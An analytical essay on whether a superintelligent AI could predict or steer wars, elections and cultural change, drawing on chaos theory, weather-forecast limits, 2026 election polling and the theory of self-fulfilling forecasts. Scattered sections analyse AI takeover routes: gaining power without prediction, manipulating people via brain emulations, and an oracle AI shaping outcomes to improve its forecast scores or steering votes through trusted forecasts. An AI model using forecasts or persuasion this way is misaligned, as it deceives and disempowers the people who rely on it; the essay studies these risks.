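# How far a very capable agent could predict and control wars, elections and cultural change

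## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far an AI much more capable than any human could predict and control wars, elections and cultural change. Some argue that battles, votes and fashions depend on so many small details that even such an AI could neither predict them reliably nor steer them. Others reply that an agent can gain great influence over them without predicting them far ahead. The answer affects how an AI system might take power from people and what might stop it.

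Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, but forecasters could not say who would win the 2024 American presidential election even as Election Day began. Espenak and Meeus map 11,898 solar eclipses in a NASA catalogue that spans five thousand years. One of them, on 27 January 2837, will be total over southern Mexico, according to ScienceAlert (2016). Silver Bulletin (2024), Nate Silver's forecasting site, ran its election model for the last time at midnight, and Kamala Harris won 40,012 of 80,000 simulations. 538 (2024), another forecasting site, gave her 50 chances in 100 and gave 49 to Donald Trump, who won the election.

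The contrast between eclipse and election forecasts depends on the question. Astronomers are less certain about where the Moon's shadow will fall than about the day of the eclipse. They know the orbits very well, but the shadow's track also depends on how far the Earth will have turned by then, and the Earth's rotation slows and fluctuates. According to Espenak's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions*, these fluctuations cannot be predicted with present knowledge. EclipseWise, an eclipse reference site, estimates the resulting error at 2.6 degrees of longitude for the year 2500 and 51.4 degrees for the year 5000. Its formula gives almost 6 degrees for 2837, or some 600 kilometres at the latitude of southern Mexico, which is too large an error to predict which towns the shadow will cross. Election forecasters, meanwhile, were fairly confident about some outcomes. The final 538 forecast could not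 separate Harris from Trump, but it gave the Republicans roughly nine chances in ten of winning the Senate, which they did.

### Laplace's intelligence

The idea that a great enough mind could predict elections as easily as eclipses is old. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything, and can work through all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace had in mind astronomy, where Edmond Halley had correctly predicted that a comet would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that it looks random only because of human ignorance. He wrote that the human mind moves towards this intelligence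 but stays "infinitely removed" from it.

The usual objection is that, even if his physics is right, no agent inside the universe has the initial conditions, which are the exact state of a system at the moment a prediction starts. Instruments have finite precision, heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales, and outside influences always affect the system slightly. The resulting errors are often harmless. An astronomer who misplaces the Moon by a metre still gets the day of an eclipse right. But small errors ruin the forecast in systems that show chaos, where the rules are fixed but tiny differences in initial conditions grow exponentially, that is, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. An error that doubles every day is about a thousand times as large after ten days and about a million times as large after twenty.

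*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), the opening essay of an investigation into chaos and the limits of intelligence, explains what chaos means for Laplace's argument. Exact laws and exact data might allow exact predictions, but in a chaotic system, nearly exact data give nearly exact predictions only for a short time. Nobody has written down the rules that govern a war or an election, so whether either is chaotic in this strict sense is a separate question.

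### What counts as a good forecast

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at every cognitive task, but still subject to physical law. Heninger and Johnson also allow it any amount of memory and computing power. This makes their argument stronger, because a limit on such an agent also limits every weaker one. But the failure of the best human forecasters at a task is, alone, little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

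Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. It is small when people already perform almost perfectly, as at tic-tac-toe, or when even the best possible performance is poor. Heninger and Johnson think some predictions about the human brain are of the second kind. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* confuses whether an AI would be omniscient with whether it could greatly outperform people. The reader argued that an AI system that did the work of trillions of clever and conscientious people, at a hundred times their speed, would be far from omniscient but still far more capable than we are.

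A forecast's performance is measured against a baseline, which is a simple forecast, such as the historical average, that a better one must beat. For weather, the baseline is what a place usually gets at that time of year, and Heninger and Johnson estimate that the large simulations do worse than this beyond about ten days. A crude baseline can stay accurate for decades. On the eve of the American midterm elections of November 2026, Stevenson (2026) noted in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate* that Kansas had elected no Democratic senator since 1932. "The Republican will win" had therefore been a perfect forecast there for over ninety years, until the Democrat won in 2026.

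Forecasters also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. More data or better reasoning would remove reducible uncertainty, which many writers call epistemic, but would leave irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. Which kind applies depends on who is forecasting and when. While a tossed coin is in the air, a spectator gives heads one chance in two and cannot improve on that by thinking harder, because the eye cannot measure the spin. A machine with a fast camera might measure the coin's speed and rotation, calculate the rest of the flight and name the side before the coin lands, so the spectator's irreducible uncertainty is reducible for the machine. Laplace made the general point: "Probability is relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge." A week before the toss, the machine would have no motion to measure and so no advantage over the spectator, unless it also had detailed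 information about the person who will throw the coin.

Some uncertainty may be impossible for any agent to remove. Heninger and Johnson argue that this is true wherever chaos amplifies atomic-scale disturbances until they have visible effects. One reader in the LessWrong discussion doubted this because chaos may describe an observer's relation to a system rather than the system itself. Another replied that even perfect knowledge of the laws does not help an agent that lacks perfect knowledge of the starting state. That reply seems right, but it does not settle how far ahead a better-informed agent can predict before it loses its advantage.

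### Four claims under one word

People who call wars or elections unpredictable may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can predict the exact course of events.
- Nobody can predict the odds, that is, how probable each outcome is.
- Nobody can steer the system towards a chosen outcome.
- No agent can gain power through the system.

Only the last of these claims directly concerns the fear of an AI takeover, and the others do not imply it, even taken together.

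A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and profits from them. Someone could likewise know the probabilities of events without knowing their exact course. Heninger and Johnson accept that this is often possible for relatively simple chaotic systems, but deny that it is possible for systems whose statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. If societies are like that, even the probabilities of events in them can't be predicted.

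An agent may be able to control an outcome even when it can't predict what would happen without its intervention. Someone who is allowed to catch a tossed coin and lay it on the table heads up doesn't need to estimate how it would have fallen. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader made a similar point about the weather, which people deal with partly by forecasting and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another insisted that no agent can control more than it can predict. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the person who lays the coin down does predict that it will stay as placed, but doesn't need to predict the toss.

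An agent can also gain power from events without steering them. Suppose an arms dealer sells the same weapons to both armies and takes payment before the battle. He does not know how the fighting will go and could not put odds on it, and because he arms both sides alike, he does not affect who wins. Whoever wins, he ends the week richer and with influential friends. He has all three kinds of weakness, but he has gained power through the war.

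This point of logic does not show that such gains could add up to control of a country, and a dealer whom either army could shoot has little security. If nobody could foresee or steer events, many routes to power would close, especially any that depend on the outcome of a particular battle. The limits on prediction are therefore evidence about what an agent could achieve, but the strength of that evidence depends on the details of each case.

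### The questions to put to each case

To judge a claim that something is unpredictable, we need to know what quantity is being forecast, how far ahead, what baseline and rival forecaster the forecast is compared with, and how the agent can intervene. "Elections are unpredictable" can be true or false depending on these details, and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good example.

On the day before the vote, the sentence was false for control of the House of Representatives. The forecast in The Economist's *As voters head to the polls, Democrats bet that discontent will power their victory* gave the Democrats a 94% chance of taking it, and they did. For control of the Senate, whether the sentence was true depended on the forecast. Stevenson reported that Nate Silver's model gave the Democrats 81.5%, while VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ gave them 68% and 65%. The Economist gave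 them 53%. The Democrats won the chamber by 56 seats to 44. One result cannot show which probability was best, but the spread suggests that part of the uncertainty lay in the forecasters' reasoning. The Economist attributed most of its caution to an assumption, based on past elections, that polls would overstate the Democrats' support by about a point.

The polls erred the other way. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that they got the direction of the election right but understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average across 27 races for governor and Senate. The error was 8.9 points in the Texas Senate race and 0.9 in the Kansas one. Someone who had only the average of the public polls and wanted to predict the size of the victory could therefore fairly have called the election unpredictable.

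However, some pollsters did much better than others. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final surveys of five organisations in six Senate races that analysts had rated as toss-ups. The average error ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The comparison is rough because Emerson's figure covers only four of the six races. Still, an AI system that beat Emerson by five points would have done no better than the New York Times and Siena.

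It is unclear how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove. Morris (2026), a pollster who had warned in September that the surveys might be understating the Democrats, blames most of the miss on pollsters' guesses about who would vote. He does not think pollsters can fix this completely. Pew Research Center considers it far too early to name a cause. Even if Morris is right, the limit he describes applies to polling, and an agent with other sources of data might not share it.

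Longer-range forecasts also face a different kind of unknown. Lindsey Graham, who had represented South Carolina in the Senate for more than twenty years, died in July 2026, and his sister Darline took his place. No forecast of the November race made in June would have included her.

The Mississippi Senate race was hard to predict partly because of a lack of polling. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) notes that it had no independent public polls, and CBS News' *These House and Senate midterm races don't have winners yet* (2026) describes it as a race that few had expected to be competitive. AP reported that the Democrat, Scott Colom, led by 43 votes after the last update of election night. By 12 November his lead was 5,611, according to Higham's *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (2026). A few decent surveys would probably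 have shown in advance that the race was close, but they would not have identified the winner, because a margin of about half a percentage point is well within the error of any poll.

In some races, even recounts produce different winners. Higham recalls that in New Hampshire in 1974, the Republican Louis Wyman first won by 355 votes, then lost a recount by 10, then won another by two. Officials then called a new election, which his opponent won by 27,000 votes. It is hard to say what a correct forecast of the first vote would have been.

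None of these forecasters was trying to influence the result. Colom's opponent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, would have won if 2,806 of his voters, about 0.3% of everyone who voted, had switched to her. A campaign able to win over that many people could have kept the seat for her. It would have had to know beforehand that Mississippi was the state to spend in, unless it had enough money to spend in every state.

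## Calculating how far ahead a sensitive system can be predicted

In a chaotic system, the time for which good data help a forecaster depends on three quantities: the error in the forecaster's picture of the starting state (d), the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful (D), and the Lyapunov time (T), in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After a time t, the error is

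d × exp(t/T)

The forecast stops being useful when this reaches D. Setting the two equal, dividing by d and taking the natural logarithm gives

t = T × ln(D/d)

If D is the baseline's typical error, t is the prediction horizon, the furthest ahead that a forecast still beats the baseline.

Because of the logarithm, large gains in precision add little time to the forecast. Suppose T is one day and a forecaster's starting error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable error. Since ln(1000) is 6.9, the forecast is useful for 6.9 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends that to 13.8 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it to 20.7.

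The horizon is proportional to the Lyapunov time, so knowing that a system is chaotic is of little use for forecasting without knowing how fast errors grow. For example, the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years. Chaos in the mantle therefore does not limit any forecast on a human timescale.

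### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified pinball machine. Three discs of radius 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball rolls without friction at a constant speed and rebounds perfectly, so anyone with a ruler and compass could trace its path.

If two balls approach the same disc along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit it where the curved surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R, where R is the disc's radius. The bounce doubles this difference, just as tilting a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two, so the paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, the balls are at least 2L/R × d apart. With Heninger's figures, 2L/R is 5, so each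 bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom (10^-10 metres) has grown by a factor of 5^12, to about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits the next disc in the centre, the other misses it.

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces. A player who knew its position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A machine that knew it to within an atom's width, a million times more precisely, could predict just under twelve, but its predictions would still fail within seconds.

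Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows a pinball's position to be known more precisely than an atom's width, which Heninger treats as the limit for any intelligence. Under the principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity, but the effect is tiny for something as heavy as a pinball. If the position of an 80-gram ball is known to an atom's width, the minimum uncertainty in its speed is less than 10^-23 metres per second. The jostling of atoms in the ball and the discs is a more plausible obstacle at that scale. Even if quantum uncertainty were the only source of error, the horizon would still be only a little over twenty bounces, because it grows with the logarithm of the precision.

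The calculation is for a ball that nobody touches. Skilled players mostly keep the ball away from the discs, and one reader of the LessWrong copy, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that the calculation therefore does not show a limit on skill.

### Is there a final limit on weather forecasts?

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a chaotic model of three equations. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather prediction, which people often associate with Lorenz, to Charney and colleagues. In 1966 they found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer simulation of the atmosphere.

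If errors of every size doubled every five days, making the starting data ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by almost 17 days. Forecasts could reach any distance into the future, given starting data of high enough but still finite precision.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that there is a limit to how far ahead some fluids can be predicted, however precisely they are measured. These fluids obey fixed rules but are "observationally indistinguishable" from systems that do not. The limit exists because small errors spread to larger scales, and errors double faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes eight days to grow from the size of a storm to the size of a continent, four days to grow from the next scale down to the size of a storm, two days for the step before that, and so on. Measuring ever smaller eddies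 would extend the forecast by eight days, then four, then two, but the total would never reach sixteen. In ordinary chaos, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast, but in these fluids each gain adds less than the one before.

Whether the atmosphere works like this depends on how its energy is divided between large and small motions. Leung's *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?*, a summary of a talk, contrasts two spectra. If energy falls with the 5/3 power of the wavenumber (a measure of how small the motions are), the steps get quicker at smaller scales and the horizon is finite. Lorenz supposed that if energy fell with the third power, the horizon would be infinite. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's theory, but many object that his model combines equations for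 two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that forecasts of medium-sized weather may often fail because of errors already present at large scales, which better observations could reduce.

Conventional simulations suggest that weather forecasts could improve somewhat. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues in which cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, which assumed a perfect model and almost perfect data, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

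Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather records. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting weather afterward so that GraphCast's forecasts matched the next 14 days as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed better than unadjusted ones until about day 30. In 61 cases adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors might affect large-scale weather only weakly.

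This method cannot produce a real forecast, because it requires data on the future weather. It is also unclear whether the adjustments made the starting conditions more accurate or merely compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

In November 2026 the same researchers cast doubt on their own interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting weather unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced GraphCast's forecast loss (its overall error score) by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting weather. Because either adjustment reduces the error, the reduction does not show that the starting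 data were at fault. The researchers now say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (adjusting to the accidents of one known outcome) begins.

It is also risky to infer the atmosphere's predictability limit from how errors grow inside an AI model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that such models are chaotic but lack the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described in 1969. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In their test on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than those in the toy atmosphere. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves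 forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report the same missing error growth in newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Their evidence is more limited because they used a single starting date, and three of their four models began with errors already at their maximum size at a scale of about 400 kilometres. Only the fourth model could show whether smaller errors grew too slowly at that scale.

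Nobody has therefore shown that the atmosphere's own limit is much longer than two or three weeks, though the success of AI models doesn't confirm that figure either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall that earlier researchers doubted anyone could forecast weather from past records alone, and that one estimate put the data needed at 10^30 years. AI models now do it with about forty years of data. The old estimate applied only to forecasting by searching the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas the networks learn general patterns and ignore much of the detail.

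### What remains predictable beyond the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster cannot predict the weather on a particular day, but can still say that July will be warmer than January and how often it usually rains. Probabilities can also remain useful for longer than a single forecast. Meteorologists run many simulations from slightly different starting states, which averages out some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that forecasts made this way have skill for up to about 23 days.

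Predicting even averages requires a good model. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some lost the seasons. The stable models tended to smooth out small disturbances rather than amplify them. These failures reflected reducible uncertainty, because the seasons themselves remained predictable.

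Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even averages and odds may be unpredictable. In a multistable system, the long-run pattern depends on how the system starts. Suppose a new country could settle into either long one-party rule or frequent changes of government, and small events in its first year decided which. Someone who couldn't measure those events precisely enough wouldn't know which set of averages to use. In a non-stationary system, the averages change unpredictably over time.

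A few regularities may remain even then. Heninger and Johnson give the example of how energy is spread across the different scales of motion in a fluid. They accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

### Chaos in neurons and brains

If human behaviour depended on chaos in the brain, the horizon formula would limit how far ahead any agent could predict it. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for such chaos, relying largely on a 2003 survey by Korn and Faure. The evidence is strongest for single neurons and small groups of neurons. Experimenters have seen individual neurons of sea slugs and lobsters fire chaotically, and have measured errors doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a network of guinea pig neurons.

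In an experiment with salamander and human retinas, the response to a flashing light became chaotic in steps as the flashes sped up. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded the same way to each flash. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve, only every fourth. Above fifteen it became chaotic, and people said the light flickered. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned. So the same tissue can be predictable or unpredictable, depending on what it is doing.

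The evidence is weaker for the human brain as a whole. Most of it comes from electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the head each record the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some researchers find signs of chaos in normal recordings, while others show that random noise could produce the same signs. During an epileptic seizure, however, the activity is plainly chaotic, and errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

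AI Impacts regards both chaos and noise as serious barriers to predicting a brain. Knowing the starting state more exactly lets a forecaster predict a chaotic system further ahead, but it doesn't help with noise that enters later.

From this evidence, AI Impacts infers that people would be harder to emulate than many writers assume. An emulation is a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would. To build one, engineers need there to be a level of detail, such as whole neurons, below which smaller events average out. There may be no such level if neurons amplify disturbances from their proteins and the proteins amplify disturbances from their atoms. AI Impacts says that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second.

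That figure seems to be the Lyapunov time mistaken for the horizon. If errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the copy's initial error is a millionth of the largest tolerable error, the copy stays useful for about twenty doublings, or six to ten seconds. At the rate measured in the guinea pig neurons, it would stay useful for a fifth of a second at most. At either rate, nobody could use it to predict what a person will do next week.

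AI Impacts also infers that people would be harder to manipulate. An AI system that could emulate someone might test thousands of messages on the copy and send the real person the one that worked best. Without a faithful copy, it would have to rely on general rules about how people react, and AI Impacts thinks even the best persuasion of that kind may not be very effective.

This inference is weaker than the one about emulation. A salesman may know which offer most customers accept without knowing what a particular customer will say in reply. Several readers of Heninger and Johnson made similar objections. One pointed out that people already manipulate each other easily without any such model. Another said it would be crazy to expect anyone to predict a person's exact thoughts days ahead, with or without chaos. The evidence on neurons rules out manipulation that depends on exact simulation,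 but it does not show how well other methods could work.

AI Impacts admits much of this. It describes its page as a starting point for discussion, not a list of conclusions, and says that it had not yet made the obvious check of how well the most capable human brainwashers have done. It accepts that some behaviour does not depend on chaos and that some of the chaos in the brain may have predictable statistics. It also notes that people can predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, since their brains are alike. It doubts Barak and Edelman's view that people with the help of narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the limits chaos puts on prediction would not prevent a takeover.

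### Complicated systems and chaotic ones

A system doesn't have to be complicated to be chaotic. A ball among three discs is chaotic, and so is Lorenz's model, which has only three equations. A computer has billions of parts but is not chaotic in this sense. As AI Impacts points out, engineers design each bit to stay at either 0 or 1, so small disturbances disappear before they can grow, and the same program with the same data gives the same result.

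Another version of the mistake is to infer chaos from a close result. The 2026 Senate race in Mississippi was so close that a small change could have reversed it, but errors in predicting it did not have to grow exponentially. If a forecaster misjudges how ten people will vote, the predicted margin is wrong by at most twenty votes, and that error does not grow. A census of voters' intentions on election day could have removed nearly all of the uncertainty about the count, whereas similar effort spent on a pinball would have made only a few more bounces predictable.

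To show that a war or an election is chaotic, a researcher would have to choose something to measure, such as the position of a front line or a party's share of the vote, and show that the gap between two almost identical starting states grows exponentially while it is small. In a laboratory, an experimenter can test this by restarting the system from nearly the same state. Meteorologists run a simulation twice with slightly different data, and they can check the simulation against real weather every day. Researchers who have only a record of the system look for times when it was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its later behavior diverged. The record must be long, the rules governing the system must have stayed the same throughout, and the researchers must show that noise would not have produced the same pattern.

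Historians cannot rerun events, and their records are short. Americans have held only sixty presidential elections, and the parties, the electorate and the means of campaigning all changed over that time. A computer model of a society could be rerun many times, but chaos in the model would be evidence about the society only if the model had already forecast real events well.

AI Impacts says it has little expertise on society and discusses only two examples in any detail. Traffic can flow chaotically, though road engineers try to prevent it. There are also reports of chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is somewhat sceptical of them because chaos and noise are hard to tell apart there. It also asks whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history, but leaves the question to historians. None of this gives a Lyapunov time for a war, an election or a cultural change, so nobody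 can yet apply the horizon formula to them.

Showing that individual people are chaotic would not give us the missing number either, because errors can grow at very different rates in different parts of the same system. Errors in predicting a voter's neurons may double every few milliseconds, even if the voter supports the same party for forty years.

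## Reasons other than chaos why social outcomes resist prediction

An election can be hard to forecast even if forecasting errors never grow exponentially. Voters may read the forecast and change their minds. A rival campaign may deliberately do what nobody expects, or someone may invent a new way of campaigning. Many voters also never tell anyone what would change their vote. More intelligence would help with some of these obstacles much more than with others.

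### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of a social outcome can change that outcome once someone learns of it or acts on it, an effect called reflexivity. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast that a bank will fail can affect what happens, because it can lead depositors to withdraw their money. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people may react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong.

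Two papers from 1954 showed that people's reactions to a published forecast do not necessarily make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper considered election polls. Both examined whether a forecaster who knows how people will react can publish a number that is still correct after they do.

Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is

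0.40 + 0.20 × the forecast share

A forecast of 0.40 produces a share of 0.48, and a forecast of 0.60 produces 0.52, so both are wrong. A forecast of 0.50 produces 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so it is correct. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

A graph shows why a fixed point often exists. If the forecast is on the horizontal axis and the result is on the vertical axis, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The response curve must start on or above the diagonal, because no candidate gets less than 0% of the vote, and end on or below it, because no candidate gets more than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that meeting point is a fixed point. The 1954 papers used a more general theorem that also covers many quantities at once.

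Even if a fixed point exists, so that a correct forecast is possible, no one may be able to identify it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every relationship in the market, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

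A forecaster who doesn't know how voters will respond to a forecast can sometimes find an accurate one by trial and error. In the example above, a pollster who publishes 48% and then polls again will find 49.6%. If she publishes that, the next poll will show 49.92%. But suppose voters favour the underdog so strongly that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by 1.2 points. A forecast of 50% would still come true, but if the pollster starts at 48% and publishes each new result, her polls will show 52.4%, then 47.1%, and keep getting further from 50%. She can fix this by publishing a figure halfway between her last forecast and the new poll, which takes her forecast from 48% to 50.2% and then to 49.98%.

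In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this process for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank's model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may switch back and forth between models forever. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of such methods, includes one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps, much as the cautious pollster does.

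Continuity is also a substantial assumption. The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), objected that voters' response to an election forecast may jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 4% of voters want a candidate to do well but not to win. They vote for her if the forecast says she will lose, giving her 52%, and against her if it says she will win, leaving her with 48%. Any published forecast of the winner will then be wrong, however intelligent the forecaster is.

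Perdomo has since proved that a forecaster who may choose at random between forecasts can always be right on average, even if the response jumps. In the example, she could toss a coin and publish either 49.9% or 50.1%. Her forecast and the candidate's share would both average 50%, but she would name the wrong winner every time. The proof also relies on learning from many similar cases, and cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many cases. A hospital that predicts heart disease may have enough patients, but sixty presidential elections are very few.

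It is unclear how much any of this matters in real elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that voters may move towards the leading party or the trailing one, and that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

A forecaster could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, but only until someone acts on it. Scriven gives the example of an insurer who rejects a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and may prove the insurer wrong.

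### Choosing which forecast comes true

A forecaster who can influence an event may be able to make it easier to predict. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecaster gives it 50%, and each extra ten points in the forecast raise the real chance by two points. A forecast of 75% would then match the real chance. But if forecasts are scored by their average squared error, the best forecast is about 83%, even though the real chance is then only about 77%. This is because making the event more certain reduces the error by more than exaggerating increases it. These numbers fit an example in which Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable forecast (here 75%) from an optimal one (about 83%).

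The difference can be much larger. In an example of Perdomo's, a forecaster who is right on average can do no better than a coin toss on any single event, which gives her a squared error of 0.25. By announcing that the event will not happen, she could reduce its chance to 1% and her error to 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that methods designed to reach a stable forecast can produce the forecast with the largest error.

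This matters for an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. In a discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one reader explained that an oracle can raise its score both by predicting more accurately and by making the outcome easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore does not guarantee honest answers. In a companion post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that ignores how the oracle's answers affect the world, so that the oracle settles on answers that are still true after it gives them.

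There may be several such answers, however. Imagine a new party that many people would support only if they thought others would. Its share of the vote responds to the published forecast like this:

| Forecast | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The response follows an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. Forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% all come true, but the 40% forecast is unstable. If a pollster publishes 41% and keeps updating, the polls rise to 42%, 44%, 48%, 56% and finally 60%. If she starts at 39%, they fall to 20%.

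A forecaster whom everyone trusts can predict that a party will win either 20% or 60% of the vote and be right either way, because voters respond to her forecast. Her choice of number decides whether the party becomes a major force, but anyone who checks her record will see only that the forecast was correct. Reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts, can therefore give forecasters power as well as make their forecasts less accurate.

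How much power a forecaster has depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes trackers, who do what they expect others to do, from hermits, who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when she could not have predicted the outcome without one. If many people are hermits, she first needs to be able to predict their behaviour.

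The main limit for an AI system among trackers is therefore trust, which intelligence alone does not provide. A good record might help the system earn trust, but a rival forecaster with an equally good record could announce 20% when the system announces 60%.

### Opponents who try to be unpredictable

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. If the predictor chooses heads with probability p and the hider does so with probability q, the predictor wins with probability

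pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When q is one half, this equals one half for any value of p. A superintelligence would therefore win half the games against a hider who tosses a fair coin, the same as any other player. If the hider chooses heads 60% of the time, a predictor who always says heads wins 60% of the games.

A predictor does worse when its opponent has more options. Scriven gives the chance of guessing correctly among n equally likely options as 1/n, and illustrates this with a Cold War example. Suppose the Soviet Union might attack either of two American cities, and the United States can defend only one of them well. The United States has a 50% chance of choosing the right city and, if it does, a 75% chance of stopping the attack, so its overall chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. If the Soviet Union adds three more cities to its list, this falls to 15%. The drawback for the attacker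 is that it may end up attacking a less valuable target.

The hider's choice has to be random from the predictor's point of view. Scriven accepts that dice are predictable in principle and suggests a quantum device, whose output nobody can predict if the usual view of quantum theory is right. He also thinks that people can easily invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, but this seems optimistic against a superintelligence. A hider who switches sides slightly too often will lose more than half the games to a predictor who notices. Random numbers from a phone would remove the habit, but would not help if the predictor had hacked the phone.

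Randomising a choice also protects only that choice. An attacker who picks a target by lot still has to build the missiles, and a defender with enough interceptors for every city doesn't need to guess the target. Deception and friction add to the uncertainty in war, but they don't guarantee unpredictability as randomising does.

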